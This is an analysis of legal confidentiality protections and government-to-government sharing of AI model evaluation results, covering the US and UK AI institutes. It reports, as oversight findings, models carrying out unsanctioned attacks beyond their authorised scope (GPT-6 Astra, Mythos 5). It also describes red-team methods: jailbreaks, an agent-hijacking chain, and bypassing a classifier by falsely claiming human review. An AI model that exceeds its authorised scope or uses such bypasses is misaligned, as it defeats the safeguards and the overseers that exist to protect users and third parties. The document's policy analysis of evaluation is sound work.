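NIST takes a much more open approach to model outputs in its ARIA programme, in which ordinary users and red-teamers (people who try to make a system misbehave) talk to companies' chatbots. Under the *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement*, the model stays on the company's servers, and the company supplies login credentials and the software that connects the model to NIST's test page. The contract classes the credentials and software as proprietary even if they aren't marked as such, and the model's replies as non-proprietary.

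NIST may use the credentials and software only for the ARIA research and may not redistribute them except as the agreement allows. It may publish the model's replies in anonymised form, together with the conversation logs, the assessors' scores and the users' questionnaire answers, and may share the replies with other companies that have submitted models. The company has no right to review a publication first. It may publish its own model's replies when the project ends, but not the rest of the logs. If the company withdraws, NIST must stop using the model within 30 days but can keep using the replies it has already collected.

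The agreement contains no clause on foreign governments, but it allows NIST to make replies and scores available to anyone, including foreign governments, at its discretion.

These terms suit ARIA because its test scenarios, which include "TV Spoilers" and "Meal Planner", produce output of little use to an attacker. The agreement also describes the programme as exploratory and excludes testing for oversight or certification. If a developer accepted the same wording for a pre-deployment test of hacking ability, it would keep control of access to the model but not of the findings or the transcripts, including any attack code in them. The wording also would not cover a safeguard design that the developer sent separately, because the contract lists only the credentials and the connecting software as proprietary.

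### What makes secrecy enforceable

A CRADA can create a binding duty of secrecy, which a non-binding memorandum does not. NIST's template becomes a contract once all parties sign it, and it then replaces any earlier understandings on the same subject, including oral ones. A developer that received a broader promise of secrecy in earlier emails would need it written into the agreement to keep it.

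The template is less helpful after a breach because it sets no compensation for a leak. Disputes go to the people who signed the agreement, and if they cannot agree, either side may terminate it, but termination does not make a published safeguard design secret again. Much of the legal force behind the non-disclosure promise comes from two statutes.

The first is the CRADA statute, the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a*. Paragraph (c)(7)(A) forbids disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a company that participates in a CRADA. It does not require the information to be marked, and it has no exception for foreign governments. Under paragraph (c)(7)(B), the laboratory's director "may" protect information that results from the research, including by exempting it from FOIA, if that information would have been confidential coming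 from a company. The food consortium's agreement uses this option. The general template does not, though the parties could add it in an annex.

The second paragraph is necessary because FOIA's Exemption 4, reproduced in a *Statutory Appendix* on the Supreme Court's website, covers commercial information "obtained from a person". A weakness that CAISI's own staff discover does not clearly fit that description. Under (c)(7)(B), the director can treat it as if it had been obtained from a person.

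Whether (c)(7) applies to a testing agreement depends on whether it is a CRADA. The statute defines a CRADA by its content, as "any agreement" in which a federal laboratory and an outside party both contribute resources to specified research, except procurement contracts and a few similar instruments. A document titled "memorandum of understanding" might therefore qualify. But NIST can also contract under other laws. The food consortium's agreement cites section 3710a, while the ARIA agreement cites two other laws instead. A developer should check whether its own agreement cites section 3710a, and ask for the citation if it is missing.

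The protection may also have limits in court. In a 2013 case summarised by the legal research service Midpage (2013), the company Hitkansut demanded CRADA records from the government in a lawsuit. The government withheld other companies' information under (c)(7)(A), and the court had to consider whether (c)(7) created a privilege against handing over evidence or only a temporary exemption from FOIA.

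The other statute, usually called the Trade Secrets Act, applies with or without a contract. The U.S. Code's *§ 1905. Disclosure of confidential information generally* makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes or operations to an extent "not authorized by law". The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee must be fired. The section covers what employees learn in their official duties or from an examination their agency carries out, so it may reach some test findings that the CRADA template leaves unprotected.

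For developers, this statute is weak because it punishes individuals and lets prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, which they rarely do. TRAC's prosecution data page, *Sec. 1905. Disclosure of confidential information generally*, listed two prosecutions for fiscal year 2026. Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant was an officer or employee of the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual *1665. Protection Of Government Property*. A British tester on an exchange at CAISI might not be one, in which case the developer would want her to sign a secrecy agreement personally.

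### How long each protection lasts

| Provision | What it covers | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| General CRADA template, secrecy clause | Proprietary Information from the company | None. The clause survives the end of the agreement. |
| General CRADA template, return clause | "Material" from the company | NIST returns or destroys it when the agreement ends, unless the parties agree otherwise in writing. |
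| ARIA agreement | Credentials and connecting software | NIST deletes them within 60 days of the project's end, but may keep one secure copy to show compliance. |
| Food consortium CRADA | Confidential results that NIST generates with the company's contributions | Five years from the date NIST generates them. |
| CRADA statute, (c)(7)(A) | Confidential information from the company | None stated. |
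| CRADA statute, (c)(7)(B) | Confidential results of the research, if the laboratory chooses to protect them | Up to five years after development, or up to 30 in some cases. |
| Trade Secrets Act | Company secrets that federal employees learn officially | None stated. |

Congress added the 30-year option in 2021 for information that could reasonably need longer protection to reach commercialization, and gave nuclear technology as an example. The option seems a poor fit for a flaw in a language model, which the developer doesn't hope to bring to market. Most models are obsolete well within five years, so five years of protection would usually be enough, except for a weakness that carries over from one model to the next.

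A confidentiality duty with no end date can still stop applying to information the developer publishes. If the developer describes part of its safeguard's design in a public report, that part is no longer Proprietary Information, regardless of the contract's survival terms.

### One test under the general template

Suppose a developer signs NIST's general template without changes. The developer gives CAISI an unmarked description of its system, a marked design for its safeguards, and a login to an unreleased model. CAISI's testers then find a way past the safeguards.

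If the marked design is confidential, privately funded and outside the six exceptions, CAISI may use it only for the research plan and needs written consent to show it to anyone else. It is less clear whether CAISI must return the design. The return clause covers "material", which more naturally describes a chemical sample than a PDF, and the template has no separate duty to return or destroy Proprietary Information. CAISI may therefore be able to hold the design indefinitely if it keeps it secret.

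The clause probably protects the unmarked description too, since it meets the definition, but CAISI could reasonably argue that the developer lost protection by failing to mark it. The two statutes don't depend on marks. If the agreement is a CRADA and the description is in fact confidential, (c)(7)(A) still forbids CAISI to disclose it. The Trade Secrets Act may also apply, although a prosecutor would be reluctant to charge an employee who had no sign that the document was secret.

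The model is confidential and privately funded, so it should count as Proprietary Information if the developer attached a notice to the login. CAISI could not share the login with UK AISI without written consent. When the project ends, the developer can disable the login. If the developer had supplied a copy of the model instead, it would have to rely on the return clause, and it would be safer for the contract to state that a copy of a model is "material".

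Nobody owns the weakness itself, because it is a fact. CAISI's written record of it is CRADA Data, which CAISI must share with the developer and which both may use. Reports by NIST employees have no copyright in the United States, so the developer cannot use copyright to stop CAISI from circulating its own report there. If the testers invented a patentable technique during the work, NIST would own it, and the developer would have an option to license it.

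Whether CAISI may tell UK AISI about the weakness depends partly on how it phrases the finding. CAISI can say that the testers got past the safeguards on 12 of 50 attempts without repeating anything from the developer's documents. But saying that the filter reads only the first 2,000 words of a request would reveal how the safeguard works. If the testers took that detail from the marked design, it remains Proprietary Information even in CAISI's own report, and CAISI needs consent to pass it on.

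If the testers worked it out by trial and error, it is unclear whether CAISI may share it. CAISI would rely on the exception for information that NIST develops "without reference to information disclosed hereunder". The developer would reply that the model itself was disclosed under the agreement, so anything the testers learned from it was developed with reference to disclosed information. That reading is plausible, but it would make almost every finding Proprietary Information, which is hard to reconcile with a template that lets both sides use CRADA Data. The Trade Secrets Act does not settle the question, because CAISI could argue that the contract authorises the disclosure. A cautious official would therefore ask the developer before sharing the finding. A developer could avoid the dispute by addressing such findings in the contract.

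### The British equivalents

UK AISI does not seem to have published a template like NIST's, but British law gives a developer some protection even without a contract. In English law, a duty of confidence can arise when someone receives confidential information in circumstances that make the obligation clear. Marking the information as confidential helps to prove the duty but is not essential. The Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018 add remedies for information that has commercial value because it is secret, provided its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Handing over an unreleased model under a memorandum with no secrecy terms might cast doubt on whether the developer took such steps.

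The Freedom of Information Act 2000, which applies to UK AISI as part of DSIT, also distinguishes between supplied and created information. Section 41 exempts information that a public authority obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be an actionable breach of confidence. It fits a developer's safeguard design better than UK AISI's own findings. Section 43 can cover the findings, because it protects trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm commercial interests, whoever created it. But it is subject to a public interest test, so harm to the company may not be enough to prevent release. Both sections concern release to the public, so if UK AISI sent a design to CAISI without permission, the developer would have to rely on its contract or on the duty of confidence.

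Britain does not appear to have a general criminal offence equivalent to the American Trade Secrets Act. The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers damaging disclosures by civil servants in fields such as defence, intelligence and international relations. It might cover disclosure of a model's ability to help design a weapon, but it would not cover an ordinary commercial secret.

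## Disclosure inside one government and to the public

The government institute that tests a model may share the results with the developer, other domestic agencies and officials who handle classified information before any foreign government asks for them. The public may also have seen part of the results by then. At each step, the developer needs to know whether the institute's duty of confidentiality also binds the next recipient.

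### Back to the developer

Developers are the least controversial recipients of test findings because they can fix the problems. In 2025 CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new vulnerabilities that CAISI found, which in some circumstances would have let an attacker control the systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws and published the account itself.

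Executive Order 14409, the basis of the White House's separate framework, gives developers no right to see their own models' scores. The order requires a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies share these assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The next sentence leaves "such a determination" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). Senator Ted Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, takes this to mean that the director decides when to share an assessment, but it could instead refer to the decision on whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

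The order's nondisclosure requirements apply to the government's access to the model, but the order has no equivalent wording for the resulting assessments.

### Other federal agencies

CAISI's main channel to other agencies is the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the US institute set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

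- the Defense Department, including the NSA;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

The members were to develop test methods and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. An evaluator who takes part in red-teaming learns much more than someone who reads only the final score, because the evaluator sees the model's replies as they appear.

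These agencies may want the results for different reasons. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it might have reasons unrelated to a model's safety to value an attack the model devised. NIST also lists a memorandum on AI evaluation between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government. A developer would not want a fault in an early version to count against its bid for a federal contract. The developer should therefore limit what recipients may do with a result as well as who may receive it.

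### The Commerce–Energy memorandum

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Commerce Department is the most detailed public text on how US agencies exchange information about models. NIST's director signed it on 22 August 2024, a week before NIST announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The public learned of it later from the Commerce Department's *Commerce Department and DOE Sign Memorandum of Understanding*.

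Under the memorandum, the Energy Department leads classified and unclassified evaluations of nuclear and radiological threats. It also tests models for chemical and biological threats before and after their release. The Commerce Department leads unclassified evaluations of a wider range of dangers, including hacking and loss of human control over a model.

Commerce also leads negotiations with AI companies for model access on behalf of both departments. Given this division of work, NIST's negotiators probably wanted terms in August 2024 that would let the Energy Department test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models too. It is unclear from the memorandum whether the companies agreed.

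Under the memorandum's terms on information exchange, the departments intend to share evaluations of AI models promptly and to mark sensitive information beforehand. If they exchange proprietary information, their coordinators and lawyers are to negotiate "any agreement required to protect such information and limit its distribution". The memorandum is therefore not itself a secrecy agreement, and it creates no legally binding obligations. If NIST shared a developer's safeguard design with a national laboratory, the developer would have to look for protection in a further agreement, its own contract with NIST or the general law.

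Another clause tasks Commerce with connecting the Energy Department with outside organisations, including foreign governments. Information shared by consent with a domestic agency could therefore end up abroad unless the consent also bars that agency from passing it on.

The memorandum runs for five years, until August 2029, but either department can leave on 30 days' notice. They may have ended or replaced it already.

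### How the circle widens

Suppose CAISI holds a developer's safeguard design under NIST's general template and wants help from the TRAINS taskforce. The developer consents in writing to sharing the design with "TRAINS members". By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies, so a consent worded this way in 2024 might cover agencies that the developer had never considered.

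The legal protection also depends on who receives the information. CAISI testers and NSA evaluators are usually federal employees, so the Trade Secrets Act applies to them. A scientist at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten laboratories (PNNL, 2024), may not be a federal employee, because private contractors run most of the national laboratories. The Commerce–Energy memorandum provides for laboratory staff to take part under those operating contracts. The developer would want to check whether the contracts protect its secrets, or have the scientist sign a confidentiality agreement herself.

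If the Energy Department then classifies the result, fewer people can read it, but the developer has less control over it because its consent would no longer be enough for publication. Even NIST staff would need a clearance and a need to know to see the result, since the memorandum sets those conditions for Commerce staff to learn classified outcomes.

Results also circulate within the British government. In December 2026, UK AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had helped review the network's security design and published a companion post on the results. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that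 the Prime Minister received the findings before the public did. It is not known whether OpenAI had to approve either disclosure.

### What has reached the public

UK AISI has become more willing to name the models it tests. In an early report, it gave models colour names such as Red and Purple, according to Longterm Wiki. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. The headline findings in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describe the field as a whole and name no company. In 2026 UK AISI published several reports on named models.

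The first of these was UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April but considered it too dangerous for general release, so most readers could not check its claims. UK AISI gave success rates for tasks of different difficulty, compared the model with named rival models and described the weaknesses of its tests, but it did not publish any attack code. Willison (2026) had linked to the report in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* by 14 April. A month later UK AISI published results for a newer version, and Shah (2026) summarised them in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

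UK AISI's results on Claude Mythos 5 reached the public in two ways. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Anthropic included some of them in its system card, a developer's own report on a model's abilities and safety. Neither that system card nor the one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 contained findings from CAISI, although CAISI was still testing models. In August, UK AISI published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that it had noticed during a cyber test. IT Brief UK reported that UK AISI stressed the configurations it had tested were not commercially available. The report was also awkward for UK AISI, which responded by tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring in its own tests.

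OpenAI and UK AISI emphasised different results for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI wrote in the system card that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. UK AISI found that Astra carried out more unsanctioned attacks than Sol in a simulation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Both findings can be true because the tests differed. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* described UK AISI's result in early September, before the institute published its own report, so at least part of the result was public around the time of release.

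| Model tested | Who published, and when | Detail disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI, in September 2025, after release | What CAISI's attack could do, and its success rate of about 50% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI, within a week of the model's announcement | Three complete takeovers of a simulated network in 10 attempts, with the computing budget and average progress |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, in its system card, and UK AISI, in August 2026, after the system card | In the incident report, unsanctioned behaviour during a test and the institute's response |
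| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI, on 28 September 2026, 25 days after release began | Complete attacks in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol, with examples of the model's methods |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI, on 1 December 2026, about two weeks after release | Success in all 12 attempts, a median cost of $168 per run, and the defences missing from the test |

None of these accounts mentions a developer reviewing or delaying a UK AISI report. The intervals don't show whether one did, since 25 days could reflect a developer's review, time to fix a problem or slow drafting. The content of the September report is better evidence, because OpenAI had reason to dislike it, and its publication suggests that the company had no unlimited veto. OpenAI could still have had a right to check the text for trade secrets, as companies do under NIST's general template.

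### The reported halt to CAISI's public reports

CAISI stopped publishing its model assessments while UK AISI was publishing more. A Wall Street Journal article of 9 June 2026, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. CAISI continued to test models internally. The same people said that White House officials had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI.

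Much of the later coverage adds little independent confirmation. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* credits the Journal and its unnamed sources. Budd's letter of 26 June refers to "reports" of a directive and cites the same article. Transformer later reported the halt as fact.

The White House neither confirmed nor denied the order in its statement to the Journal. Its spokeswoman said the administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross. The executive order doesn't mention CAISI or include any instruction to stop publishing.

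The evidence that CAISI stopped publishing its research is stronger than the evidence that it was ordered to. On 8 November the Associated Press reported as fact that the centre had stopped publishing and that Congress had begun asking why in August, but it did not identify who had made the decision. No public document appears to confirm who gave the instruction, which results it covered or when it would end. If the halt was meant to last only until the White House framework was ready, it should have ended in August, but CAISI had not resumed publication by November.

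Developer secrecy is a poor explanation for a halt to all of CAISI's reports. The two evaluations that Budd cites were of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download and test such models, so CAISI needed no testing agreement. Meanwhile, OpenAI was urging the administration to preserve CAISI's power and give it more resources. Even when an agreement permits publication, officials can withhold results for their own reasons.

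### Withholding results

The clearest reason to withhold results is that some would help attackers. Transcripts plainly would, and scores can too. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview's performance kept improving as its computing budget grew. Willison relays Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must therefore spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. Attackers can also infer from the result that it is worth spending more on computing.

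Every extra copy of a secret also raises the risk of a leak. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute described recent changes to the security of its evaluations and acknowledged "the work that remains". A developer could reasonably ask the institute to finish that work before it sends a safeguard design to several other offices.

One argument against publishing findings is that developers will share less if they expect embarrassment. Because testing is voluntary, a company could supply only the public version of its model, or no model at all. The risk is real, but publication has not visibly ended cooperation in Britain. OpenAI gave UK AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, some weeks after the institute's unflattering report on GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI may have shared this version before the report appeared, and one company's behaviour is weak evidence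 of how others would respond.

But buyers, legislators and other governments cannot check a result they never see. A software company that read only OpenAI's summary of GPT-6 Astra's alignment would have learned that the model was better at respecting limits. It would have needed UK AISI's report to learn that the model sometimes attacked targets outside the scope of its task, which matters if the company plans to let the model work unsupervised. Budd says CAISI's work on DeepSeek helps businesses avoid unsafe models, and he asks the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible".

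Some critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the centre's findings could be altered or softened to suit the industry. If the reports are secret, Congress cannot easily tell whether this has happened. A foreign government without its own access to a model is in a similar position, since it has to rely on what the developer says.

The White House framework does not require anyone to release results or name the companies taking part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials declined to identify who had seen the framework when they finished it in August. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that this secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, because officials left most open-source developers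 out of the preview.

The reasons for secrecy are much stronger for transcripts and safeguard designs than for scores, especially once a model is on sale. UK AISI's 2026 reports suggest that an institute can publish useful scores without publishing the attacks. But the reports are selective, and because the British government won't list the models it tests, outsiders cannot tell which results are missing.

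## How results have passed between governments

An institute that has tested a model can forward its results to another country's government without publishing them, or the developer can give the model to both governments so that each runs its own tests. Both have happened between Britain and the United States since 2024. Officials and companies tend to call both practices collaboration, but only forwarding results is onward sharing.

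### The Claude 3.5 Sonnet transfer

The clearest case of forwarding dates from June 2024. Anthropic wrote in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, its launch post for that model, that it had given UK AISI the model before release, and that UK AISI had finished its tests and shared the results with the US institute "as part of a Memorandum of Understanding". Anthropic linked the memorandum to the partnership that the two institutes had announced earlier that year.

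Anthropic referred only to "results", which could mean a page of scores, a full report or the transcripts. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, quotes Anthropic's model card, which describes the tested version as "near-final". The post suggests that UK AISI had only shallow access, because Anthropic would probably have mentioned anything deeper and because it described its own techniques for getting around refusals as internal. If so, UK AISI had few of Anthropic's secrets to pass on, but the argument rests largely on what Anthropic did not mention.

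The memorandum was most likely the US–UK one of April 2024. Anthropic's sentence could also refer to another memorandum under the same partnership, but none seems to have been made public.

Anthropic knew about the transfer by 20 June, the day it released the model, and reported the transfer as a point in its own favour. The company therefore probably approved of it, though it is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether UK AISI had asked for permission or needed it.

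The US institute had no announced agreement with Anthropic until 29 August. Any duty it had in June to keep the results secret probably came from conditions that UK AISI attached to them or from general US law, such as the Trade Secrets Act. For a developer, the main weakness of forwarding is that its contract binds the institute that sends the results but not necessarily the one that receives them.

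### The US–UK partnership memorandum

The full text of the April 2024 memorandum does not appear to be public, but the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises its key elements. The two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, explore staff exchanges, and run at least one joint test on "a publicly accessible model". They also intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

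The word "contracts" most naturally means that an institute cannot use the partnership as a reason to break a promise of secrecy to a developer. As summarized, the memorandum does not itself require the developer's consent to sharing, but leaves the matter to the agreement between the developer and the institute.

That protection may be narrower than it looks. If a developer hands over a model under a non-binding memorandum, without a secrecy contract, there may be no contract that limits the sharing. The developer would then have to rely on "national laws", which in Britain include the duty of confidence.

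The summary does not specify who decides whether a contract permits a transfer, or whether the receiving institute may share the information with other agencies in its own government. It also has no rule on sending the information to a third country, although both governments committed to developing similar partnerships with other countries. The full text may cover some of these points.

In *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the US Department of Commerce announced that both countries would share "vital information" about the capabilities and risks of AI models, and that the institutes would be able to work "seamlessly" together. The announcement did not mention contracts or any other limit, so a developer that read only the American announcement would not have known that its own contract might take precedence.

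It is unclear whether the 2024 memorandum still governs transfers between the institutes. The UK government now labels its summary of the memorandum as a publication of the previous government, but that label is an archive notice and doesn't repeal anything. The later US–UK memorandum on technology does not settle the question either. A developer negotiating now would be safer putting the limit on onward sharing in its own agreement than relying on the word "contracts" in a document that may have lapsed.

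### The joint tests of late 2024

After the August agreements, the US institute no longer depended on UK AISI for results from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. According to their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), each ran independent tests during a limited period of access, and they gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release. In NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a shorter public account, the institutes describe the tests as "separate but complementary".

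| Subject | US AISI's tests | UK AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Public multiple-choice questions, with and without software tools | Findings not published |
| Hacking | 40 public challenges, of which the model solved 32.5% | 47 challenges, 32 of them private. The model solved 36% of those at "apprentice" level |
| Software and AI development | A public set of tasks on improving AI models, with an average improvement of 57% on a scale where 100% is the best human result | Private tasks. The model solved 66% of those in software engineering |
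| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks (inputs that make a model answer requests it should refuse), which worked in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks, which routinely worked |

UK AISI and its American partner mainly had parallel access, with each institute testing the model and producing its own results. But some findings must have passed between them, because they helped each other interpret the results and published a joint report. It is uncertain how much they shared. UK AISI withheld its biology findings from the public, and the institutes did not say whether it had shown them to its American partner.

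The table also suggests a reason for caution about sharing that is unrelated to the developer. The US institute used mostly public material, whereas UK AISI had written many of its own tests. A transcript of a private test reveals its questions, so if UK AISI withholds one from a foreign partner, it may be protecting its own work rather than Anthropic's.

Anthropic clearly agreed to both sets of tests, because neither could have happened without its help. The institutes also planned further tests after release "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies", which implies that they thought their access came from those agreements. It is less certain that Anthropic formally agreed to let the institutes compare results, although NIST's August announcement had given it notice that they might.

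US AISI and UK AISI ran similar tests on OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, but did not test its safeguards. Their report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) again describes independent tests and early feedback to the developer. The institutes used different hacking tests, so their scores are not directly comparable. US AISI used 40 public challenges and found that o1 solved 45% of them within ten attempts. UK AISI used its own collection and found that o1 solved 79% of the easier challenges and 46% of those at the next level.

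For the American hacking tests, specialists from two other US agencies, CISA and the NSA, reviewed transcripts of o1's attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were and on the model's strengths and limitations. This is firm evidence that agencies within the US government shared raw outputs. The institutes did not report sharing transcripts between the US and the UK, and UK AISI had less need of them because it could produce its own.

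OpenAI agreed to both tests. In the o1 system card, it acknowledged that both institutes had evaluated a version of the model before release and noted that the card did not include their results. The institutes published the results themselves.

Direct access also helped the institutes understand their results. The version of o1 they tested lacked some safeguards planned for the public release, and it often made errors when using software tools or formatting its answers. The testers had to adapt their own software to recover from these errors. A government that received only the final scores might not have known that a more polished version could do better, unless the sender explained this.

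### Access to safeguards in 2025

The work that the two companies described in September 2025 involved more of their confidential material. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI and UK AISI each evaluated several versions of the company's classifiers, the systems that detect and block jailbreaks, under their "respective agreements". This wording suggests that each government had its own agreement with Anthropic, rather than the institutes sharing one contract or passing a single right of access between them.

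Anthropic gave the government testers models with and without safeguards, details of how the safeguards worked, and the scores that its classifiers assigned to their attempts. Among other things, the testers found that they could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic has since fixed this. Before the fix, anyone who read a one-sentence description of the false claim could have tried the attack, so findings about safeguards can need more careful handling than a success rate does.

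Anthropic attributes the discoveries to "government red-teamers" and mostly does not say which institute made them. It also gave the testers a record of known vulnerabilities. If that record included flaws that one institute had found, the other could have learned about them directly from Anthropic. Whether this happened is not public, but the arrangement would be simple for a developer that wants to control who learns what, because it receives both institutes' findings and can decide which ones to pass on.

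OpenAI described separate work by CAISI and UK AISI. CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, including the two that allowed someone to take over the agent's session, and OpenAI fixed these within one business day. UK AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. From May 2025 it had prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of OpenAI's internal safety monitors. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI did not mention CAISI or UK AISI sending its findings to the other.

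The American account puts more emphasis on joint work. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says that CAISI's research and evaluations "were completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". The UK institute said that one purpose of its work with developers was to equip "governments", in the plural, with an understanding of AI's risks.

These accounts are compatible with the companies' accounts. The two institutes could have worked in partnership by dividing up subjects, agreeing on methods or discussing general lessons, without exchanging transcripts. They may also have exchanged detailed findings with the companies' permission. The 2025 posts are therefore good evidence that both developers agreed to parallel access, but weak evidence about whether either institute forwarded results to the other.

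### The international network's exercises

More countries have taken part in joint tests through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has published three exercises, in which participants exchanged information much more freely than the US and UK did in their tests of unreleased models. The first two exercises used only open-weight models, which anyone can download.

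In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B on ordinary benchmarks, such as school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the pilot as a "proof-of-concept" and did not cite confidentiality as a reason for using an open model. The choice was unsurprising, since the April 2024 memorandum had already envisaged a joint test on a publicly accessible model.

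The three institutes tested the same model on the same mathematics benchmark, but their scores initially differed by more than five percentage points. They exchanged code and output logs, reviewed the transcripts together, and found that the differences came from how each institute's software extracted answers and limited the length of the model's replies. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American score of 96.4%.

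If governments share scores but withhold transcripts to protect confidentiality, testing errors can be harder to find. A foreign institute that had received only Singapore's score of 89.9% might have concluded that the model was worse at mathematics than it was. The institutes needed the transcripts to find the error. Sharing transcripts created little risk with Llama, but it would be harder to arrange for an unreleased model's hacking tests.

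The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how models behave in different languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that members translated 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Singapore ran the main tests, and experts in the other countries then reviewed the replies in their own languages. The British institute ran the hacking tests, including one that France had developed internally. Countries therefore shared model outputs and a private test with each other, but did not share any developer's confidential information.

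The third exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from eight countries and the European Commission, but none from the United States, which had helped to lead the pilot.

For the part of this exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the institutes used two closed-weight models and two open-weight ones, and identified them only as Models A to D. Nothing in the description of the four models indicates that they were unreleased, and a closed-weight model can be on sale to anyone with an account. The use of closed models therefore does not show that developers had agreed to let confidential material circulate through the network. Seah and colleagues explain that they chose the models for variety in size and in whether the weights were open, and do not give confidentiality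 as a reason.

Singapore ran the main tests and sent the other institutes the agents' outputs, including their reasoning, tool use and final answers, with instructions for grading them. South Korea also tested Model A, a closed model, so it must have had some access of its own.

| Exercise | Models | What passed between institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B, open-weight | Code, output logs and transcripts |
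| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | Translated prompts, model replies and a French internal test |
| Agents, report published in 2026 | Two closed-weight and two open-weight models in the fraud and leakage part, all unnamed | Tasks, tools, and records of the agents' reasoning and actions |

Open models are convenient for the network's joint tests because every institute can download and run the same version, and nobody has to negotiate access for ten members. The network's use of them therefore doesn't prove that secrecy agreements ruled out other models. The US and UK institutes had already published joint results on a model they had tested before release.

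Institutes that take part in a joint test don't all learn the same things. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined each member's role in the three exercises and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from grading outputs to writing new tasks on fraud, but the researchers found no record of Kenya running a model. An institute in that position can judge the replies it receives, but must ask whoever has the model if it wants to try a different question.

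### Sharing methods without results

Institutes can also help each other without discussing any particular model, as in the French test in the second exercise. In another example, the US institute used Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing framework, when it tested o1. It could learn how UK AISI built its tests from the published software, without needing OpenAI's permission.

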